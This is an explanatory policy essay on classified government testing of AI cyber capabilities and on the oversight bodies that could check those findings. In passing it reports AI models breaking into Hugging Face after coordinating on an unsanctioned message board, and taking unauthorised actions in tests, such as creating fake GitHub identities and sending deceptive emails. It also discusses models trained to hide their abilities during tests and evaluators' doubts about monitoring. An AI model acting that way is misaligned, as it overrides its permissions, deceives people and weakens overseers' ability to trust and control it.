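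Customers don't know whether their suppliers have early access to the best models, or how likely the government is to cut off that access. On 12 June, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted its controls on 30 June. It had used an export-control power, so publishing the August framework would not have prevented a similar order. But a business that builds its products on Tern would still like to know what sort of test result might lead to the model being withdrawn. The head of Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigators, supports the lawsuit (Rothrock (2026), in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*).

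When test results are classified, researchers can't learn from other people's mistakes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Other laboratories could use this information to check their own test environments for the same weakness. Protect Democracy complains that evaluators can't find out whether the government's review tests for such behaviour. If the NSA had discovered the message board during a classified test, other developers might have had to find the weakness themselves.

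Allied governments are also unsure what the newest models can do. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. A country whose power stations run the same software as America's needs to fix it just as much, but may have to do so without knowing how good those models are at breaking in.

Operators of critical infrastructure probably have the most to lose when test results are classified. The Brennan Center lists banks, utilities and hospitals among those that could use a model like Mythos to find and fix holes in their systems. Hospitals on the list of trusted partners get a head start on repairs, while other hospitals get neither the model nor its test score, even though the score alone could persuade their managers to install security updates this week instead of next month.

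### What Britain published

AISI was much more open on 1 December 2026, when it published the Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It disclosed the success rates and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was $168. It also found that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

An attacker can't learn from those figures which flaws the models used or how to repeat the attack, but the figures are still very useful to a defender. At $168, an ordinary criminal can afford a skilled break-in if they can get a copy of a model without safeguards.

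AISI also disclosed the weaknesses of its test. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. A reader can therefore treat the result as strong evidence about the models' skill and weaker evidence about what they would do to a well-run company. If AISI had classified the details and announced only that both models had passed, nobody outside would have known about the error.

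The institute was similarly frank about its cyber tests in July, when models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI admitted that it did not fully understand why the models did this. The finding was embarrassing for a government body, and officials might be tempted to hide such findings by classifying them.

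The comparison with the NSA is not entirely fair, because AISI built Zero Energy as a test and OpenAI already had both models in use. An agency that tested an unreleased model on a replica of an enemy's network would have to withhold more. But it could still publish the number of runs and successes, the cost and any mistakes in the setup, perhaps on the day the developer released the model.

### How often officials classify too much

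The best official figures on over-classification are old, and none concern AI. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office audited a sample of 1,353 records from the more than 25,000 that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives, saying they contained secrets. The auditors judged that 64% of the sample clearly met the standard for classification, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable.

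So the agencies were clearly wrong in about a quarter of cases, and possibly in more than a third. Most of these papers were old and had already been public, so they are easier to dismiss as harmless than a new report on Tern, and the error rate for new secrets could be lower. Some insiders have guessed that it is higher. When a House subcommittee pressed Carol Haave, a senior security official in the Defense Department, for an estimate in 2004, her informed guess was that about half of classified information might be over-classified.

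Officials' incentives make either figure believable. They are unlikely to suffer for classifying a harmless score but could lose their careers for releasing a dangerous detail. A busy official may also find it easier to classify a whole report than to separate the router's name from the number of tasks line by line.

Delayed disclosure does more harm with AI test results than with most secrets because the results go out of date quickly. A diplomatic cable may still interest historians after the usual ten years of secrecy, but by then a 2026 model's cyber score would be useless to anyone deciding whether to install a security update. Test results would need a much earlier review, perhaps when the developer releases the model and again when the manufacturer fixes any flaw the tests revealed.

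### A score of 22 out of 40

An agency can keep all its tasks secret and still let outsiders judge how reliable its conclusion is. Suppose the NSA has 40 secret tasks and labels a model "covered" if it solves at least 50% of them. A model called Tern solves 22, or 55%, and gets the label.

Forty tasks are a small sample of the hacking problems that Tern might meet, and a different set of 40, equally hard on average, would probably have produced a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For 22 successes in 40 attempts, Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives an interval of about 40% to 69%. The 50% threshold is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether Tern's true success rate is above or below it.

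Mistakes would be common near the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 45% should not get the label, but it would get it about 32% of the time by solving 20 or more of the 40 tasks. A model with a true rate of 55% should get the label but would miss it about 21% of the time.

If the NSA announces only that Tern is covered, nobody outside the agency can distinguish this result from a score of 40 out of 40. If it also publishes the number of tasks and the score, anyone can work out that the decision was close. Tern's developer could then reasonably ask for a second test with new tasks, and a bank could take some extra care without assuming the worst. Publication would also help the agency when it had a strong case. A score of 36 out of 40 gives an interval of roughly 77% to 96%, which a developer would struggle to dispute.

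The calculation assumes that the tasks are fairly independent. If ten of them involve the same kind of router, Tern may pass or fail all ten together, and the real uncertainty is larger than the interval implies. The NSA could deal with this by stating how many distinct groups the tasks fall into, without naming the groups. More tasks would also narrow the interval, but slowly. With 220 successes in 400 tasks, it would run from just over 50% to about 60%, which barely clears the threshold.

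An unscrupulous developer could learn from the score that Tern has to fail three more tasks to escape the label. But it wouldn't know which tasks those were, so it would have to make Tern worse at hacking in general or train it to hide its ability during tests. Hiding ability is a real danger, but a developer could attempt it just as easily if the NSA had published only the label.

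## Who can check findings that the public cannot see

Outsiders can check the NSA's arithmetic from a published score of 22 out of 40, but they have to trust that its tasks were sound. If a setup mistake had made ten of the tasks impossible, Tern's score would be too low, and readers could not tell. Even when a finding is correct, the few people who see it may be too busy with something else to act on it, or an official may soften it before it reaches anyone who would. To notice these problems, a person needs access to the secret material and a job that doesn't depend on the agency that produced it.

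### One agency as standard-setter and judge

On the usual reading of Executive Order 14409, the NSA Director sets the performance threshold for a model to count as covered and decides whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this concentrates authority without outside validation, leaving no one with the relevant expertise to catch errors.

Suppose the threshold is half of the 40 tasks, and Tern solves 22. A Director who did not want to label Tern, perhaps because its developer is a valued supplier, could raise the threshold to 60%, or 24 tasks. Nobody would have to falsify anything, and the change would look like the routine benchmark maintenance that the order requires. If another body set the threshold, the Director would have to misreport Tern's score to avoid labelling it, and the testers would know the reported score was false.

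The federation slightly overstates the problem. The White House order gives other departments a role in designing the process and requires the Director to consult several officials, any of whom could object. But they all work for the President, so they are a poor check on a decision the President wants.

It is fairly normal for one agency to both set standards and run tests. An Associated Press article on ABC News describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Anyone who thinks those standards are too lax can use the agency's data to argue for stricter ones. The NSA's double role is much more worrying because both its standard and its results are secret.

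### Does the order shut everyone out?

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that there is a reason to classify the benchmark because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. But she criticizes the order on oversight, writing that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives the Government Accountability Office (GAO) no role, and leaves no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests.

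The order mentions none of the three, but they keep the powers they already have. An executive order can't override a statute, and this one requires officials to carry it out consistently with the law. A congressional committee can still ask the NSA for a briefing or GAO for a review. Anyone can still request records, as Protect Democracy did for the August framework.

In practice, Hickok is mostly right about the last route. Classified records are exempt from disclosure, and a 1959 law also protects information about the NSA's activities. Protect Democracy has not managed to get even the framework.

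The developer has the best reason to contest a mistake, but the order also provides that it creates no right enforceable in court. Tern's developer could try to sue under another law, but a judge might well ask how a label with no formal consequences had harmed the company, and the developer would be arguing about a test it hadn't seen.

Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria, take comments and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison works well for the procedure but less well for the test itself, because publishing an AI model's test results could make the model easier to exploit, which isn't true of a car's crash report.

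### CAISI's line to the White House

The Associated Press reported in the same article, on 8 November 2026, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement anonymously, to protect people who still worked there.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons might be political, and that someone might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Defenders said the arrangement might bring prominence and money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

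The article doesn't report that anyone has altered a finding. CAISI never had much protection from politics, because it belongs to a department whose Secretary the President appoints. The informality seems new, and a phone call to change a report might not leave a record the way a formal order does.

The White House's authority is a better defence of the arrangement than prominence. The White House can order the NSA or a weapons laboratory to test a model or act on a bad result, which CAISI can't do. A direct line to the White House may therefore make officials less likely to ignore a finding about Tern, but it may also make it easier for them to change one.

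Something similar has already happened at the Commerce Department. In September 2019 its weather agency issued an unsigned statement supporting President Trump's claim that a hurricane threatened Alabama, and criticising its own forecasters for denying it. The department's inspector general investigated and blamed Commerce officials for pushing the agency into the statement. But the public could check that statement against the original forecast and the hurricane's actual path. With CAISI's reports halted, the public would have no original to compare with an altered finding about Tern. The testers could at least deposit a signed copy of each result with the inspector general before anyone outside the centre saw it.

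### What METR found with privileged access

Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models in August 2026 and let the evaluators at METR read a fuller, private version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether models that pursue unintended goals could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

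A careful reader of the public version could therefore have judged the overall risk correctly and still overestimated how well the monitoring works. That matters because keeping the risk low will depend more on monitoring as models improve.

METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

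METR found a similar gap on another subject. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it hid how close the result was, as would an announcement that Tern was "not covered" after it solved 19 of 40 tasks.

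METR wrote that review as part of a larger assessment, for which Anthropic gave it a lot of other private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Most of the evaluators thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

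Outsiders can misjudge how good a safeguard is when someone else chooses which examples they see, whether that person is a company lawyer or a classification officer. But none of this shows that the NSA's secrets conceal poor work. Both gaps concern one company, which invited the reviewers in and was hiding things from competitors, not from foreign spies. Secret evidence could just as easily make a reviewer think better of a government programme.

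METR could complain publicly about redactions and walk away, whereas a cleared reviewer who described withheld evidence without permission could go to prison. But Anthropic chose to give METR access and could refuse to do so again, although that access has been growing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff began to get nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

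A government could easily copy one of METR's practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, opens with a short statement that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A cleared reviewer of Tern's test could publish a similar sentence without revealing anything about routers. The NSA would have to agree in advance that the reviewer could also write that redacted information was important.

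Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this sort of trust is enough. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Her argument is convincing for misalignment, where two competent reviewers can disagree about the same evidence, but less so for cyber tests. A cleared reviewer can check the logs to see whether Tern got into the router, although how much danger follows from that is still a matter of judgement.

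### Cleared research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are laboratories and institutes that universities or nonprofits run for the government. The proposal, published in October 2026, names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
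- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All of them have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation concedes that another step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

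Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which an assessor examines a service and an agency decides whether to authorise it. The centres could catch a badly built task or a setup error, but they couldn't force the NSA to act on it.

They would be independent of Tern's developer but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four. The Center for Communications and Computing works mainly for the NSA, so its findings could embarrass the customer that pays its staff.

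Missile defence offers a discouraging precedent. In 1998 the Defense Department had a team that included scientists from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory review a contractor's claim that its software could distinguish a mock warhead from decoys. The team concluded that the software was well designed, but GAO reported in 2002 that the team had not processed the raw data from the flight test, so its review neither proved nor disproved the claim. When MIT tried to investigate the laboratory's role, it could not get the classified material for years.

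The assessors should rerun some of the tests themselves instead of reading the NSA's summary. Letting them send a dissenting report straight to Congress would also help. With those two changes, the proposal would answer much of the objection that the same body sets the standard and judges whether it has been met, at least for technical errors.

The federation also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would make one kind of favouritism visible even if the list of partners stayed secret, because a hospital that met the criteria and was turned down would know it had grounds to complain.

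### Congress and its auditors

Several existing bodies can already look at secret programmes, and American law gives them quite different powers:

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional intelligence and armed services committees | Classified briefings and documents. The law requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. | Testimony and documents, by subpoena. Congress can also cut a programme's money or change the law. |
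| GAO | Most agency records, although intelligence agencies have often resisted. | It can sue for records, but not about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. It can only recommend changes. |
| NSA inspector general | Nearly everything inside the agency. | Documents from companies, by subpoena. It can only recommend changes. |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records relevant to its work on counterterrorism. | It can ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena. It can only recommend changes. |

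The committees have the strongest powers, and their elected members don't need clearances. But the NSA could argue that testing a commercial model isn't an "intelligence activity", and that the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed therefore doesn't apply. A sentence in the next defence bill could settle this by requiring a classified report on every determination.

Their record is mixed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of the CIA's secret prisons and brutal interrogations is probably its best work of this kind. Its staff went through more than six million pages of documents and found that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House. But the CIA did not brief the full committee until 2006, about four years after the programme began. The investigation started in 2009, and the public summary appeared at the end of 2014. On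 that timetable, Tern would be obsolete before senators learned about a mistake in its test.

Legislators who learn a secret may be unable to use it. Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, but could only hint at it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and Wyden couldn't publicly correct him. The public found out three months later from Edward Snowden's leak.

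Committees can catch an ignored finding more easily than a wrong one. If the NSA tells them that Tern is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, any member can ask why. But spotting a faulty task takes technical staff, and committees have few. Developers could help by telling members what they know, but Trump's November order on contractors' dealings with Congress may discourage those with government contracts from doing so.

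GAO is slower to start but better at this sort of detail. Its missile-defence review is a useful model because it examined a disputed test in a sensitive programme and published a clear account of which conclusions the evidence could support. A similar review of the NSA's benchmark could establish, without naming any of the tasks, whether the agency applies its threshold consistently.

### Inspectors general

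An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The NSA's inspector general could compare a determination on Tern with the original test logs, a task that requires patience more than AI expertise, and find out whether anyone had changed the threshold after seeing the score.

The Justice Department's inspector general has shown how many errors a reviewer with access to secret files can find. American officials who want to wiretap a suspected foreign agent apply to a secret court, where usually only the government appears. In 2019 the inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The office then examined a sample of 29 other applications that cleared lawyers and judges had already approved. The FBI couldn't find the supporting file for four of them,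 and all of the other 25 contained apparent errors or facts without proper support.

That is the best reason to expect an inspector general to be useful here. In the NSA's procedure, as in the secret court's, the people deciding see a file that the other side can't. The remedy was also simple, because the auditors only had to ask for the document behind each claim.

However, an inspector general is easier to remove than a committee. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the eight who had sued. The Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can also stop an investigation by the NSA's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to Congress. The office is therefore a good check on carelessness but a weaker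 one on decisions the President cares about.

### The civil-liberties board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members from both parties, all with security clearances. After Snowden's leak, it studied the NSA's collection of phone records and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of the board recommended ending the programme. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

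The board showed that a cleared body can examine a secret programme, disagree with the agency about whether it works, and explain why in public. But it did this only after a leak had made the programme famous. Its remit is counterterrorism, so it couldn't review Tern's cyber score unless Congress extended that remit. Such a body can also stop working quickly, as this one did in January 2025 when Trump removed three members and left it without a quorum.

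Hickok asks what happens when the NSA gets early access to systems trained on enormous quantities of data about ordinary people. Privacy specialists would be more useful on that question than in judging whether a hacking test is well built. A board with a wider remit could check whether the agency's staff use the 30 days of early access only for testing.

### Declassification on a timetable

Only people with a clearance can check a finding while it is classified, so there will always be few checkers. Declassification lets everyone else check it later. If the NSA had to publish Tern's full score sheet 18 months after the test, along with the tasks based on flaws that manufacturers had since fixed, researchers could run the same tasks on an open-weight model of similar ability. A large difference in scores would suggest a problem with the original test. Researchers could also see whether models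 just below the threshold turned out to be as dangerous as those just above it.

This would come too late to stop Tern's release. It would still give officials a reason to be careful, since their names would be on a document that rivals and journalists would read while they were in their jobs. Under the usual ten-year limit, most of them would have left those jobs before the document was read.

Release dates are easy to postpone, though. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all the government's records on President Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, but it allowed the President to delay any records whose disclosure would cause harm. Trump and Biden both used that power, and a large release of the remaining files came only in March 2025, more than 60 years after the killing. A timetable for AI tests would need a stricter rule. An official who wanted to keep Tern's score secret for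 longer could be required to name the task that was still dangerous and release the rest, and the inspector general could check the official's claim.
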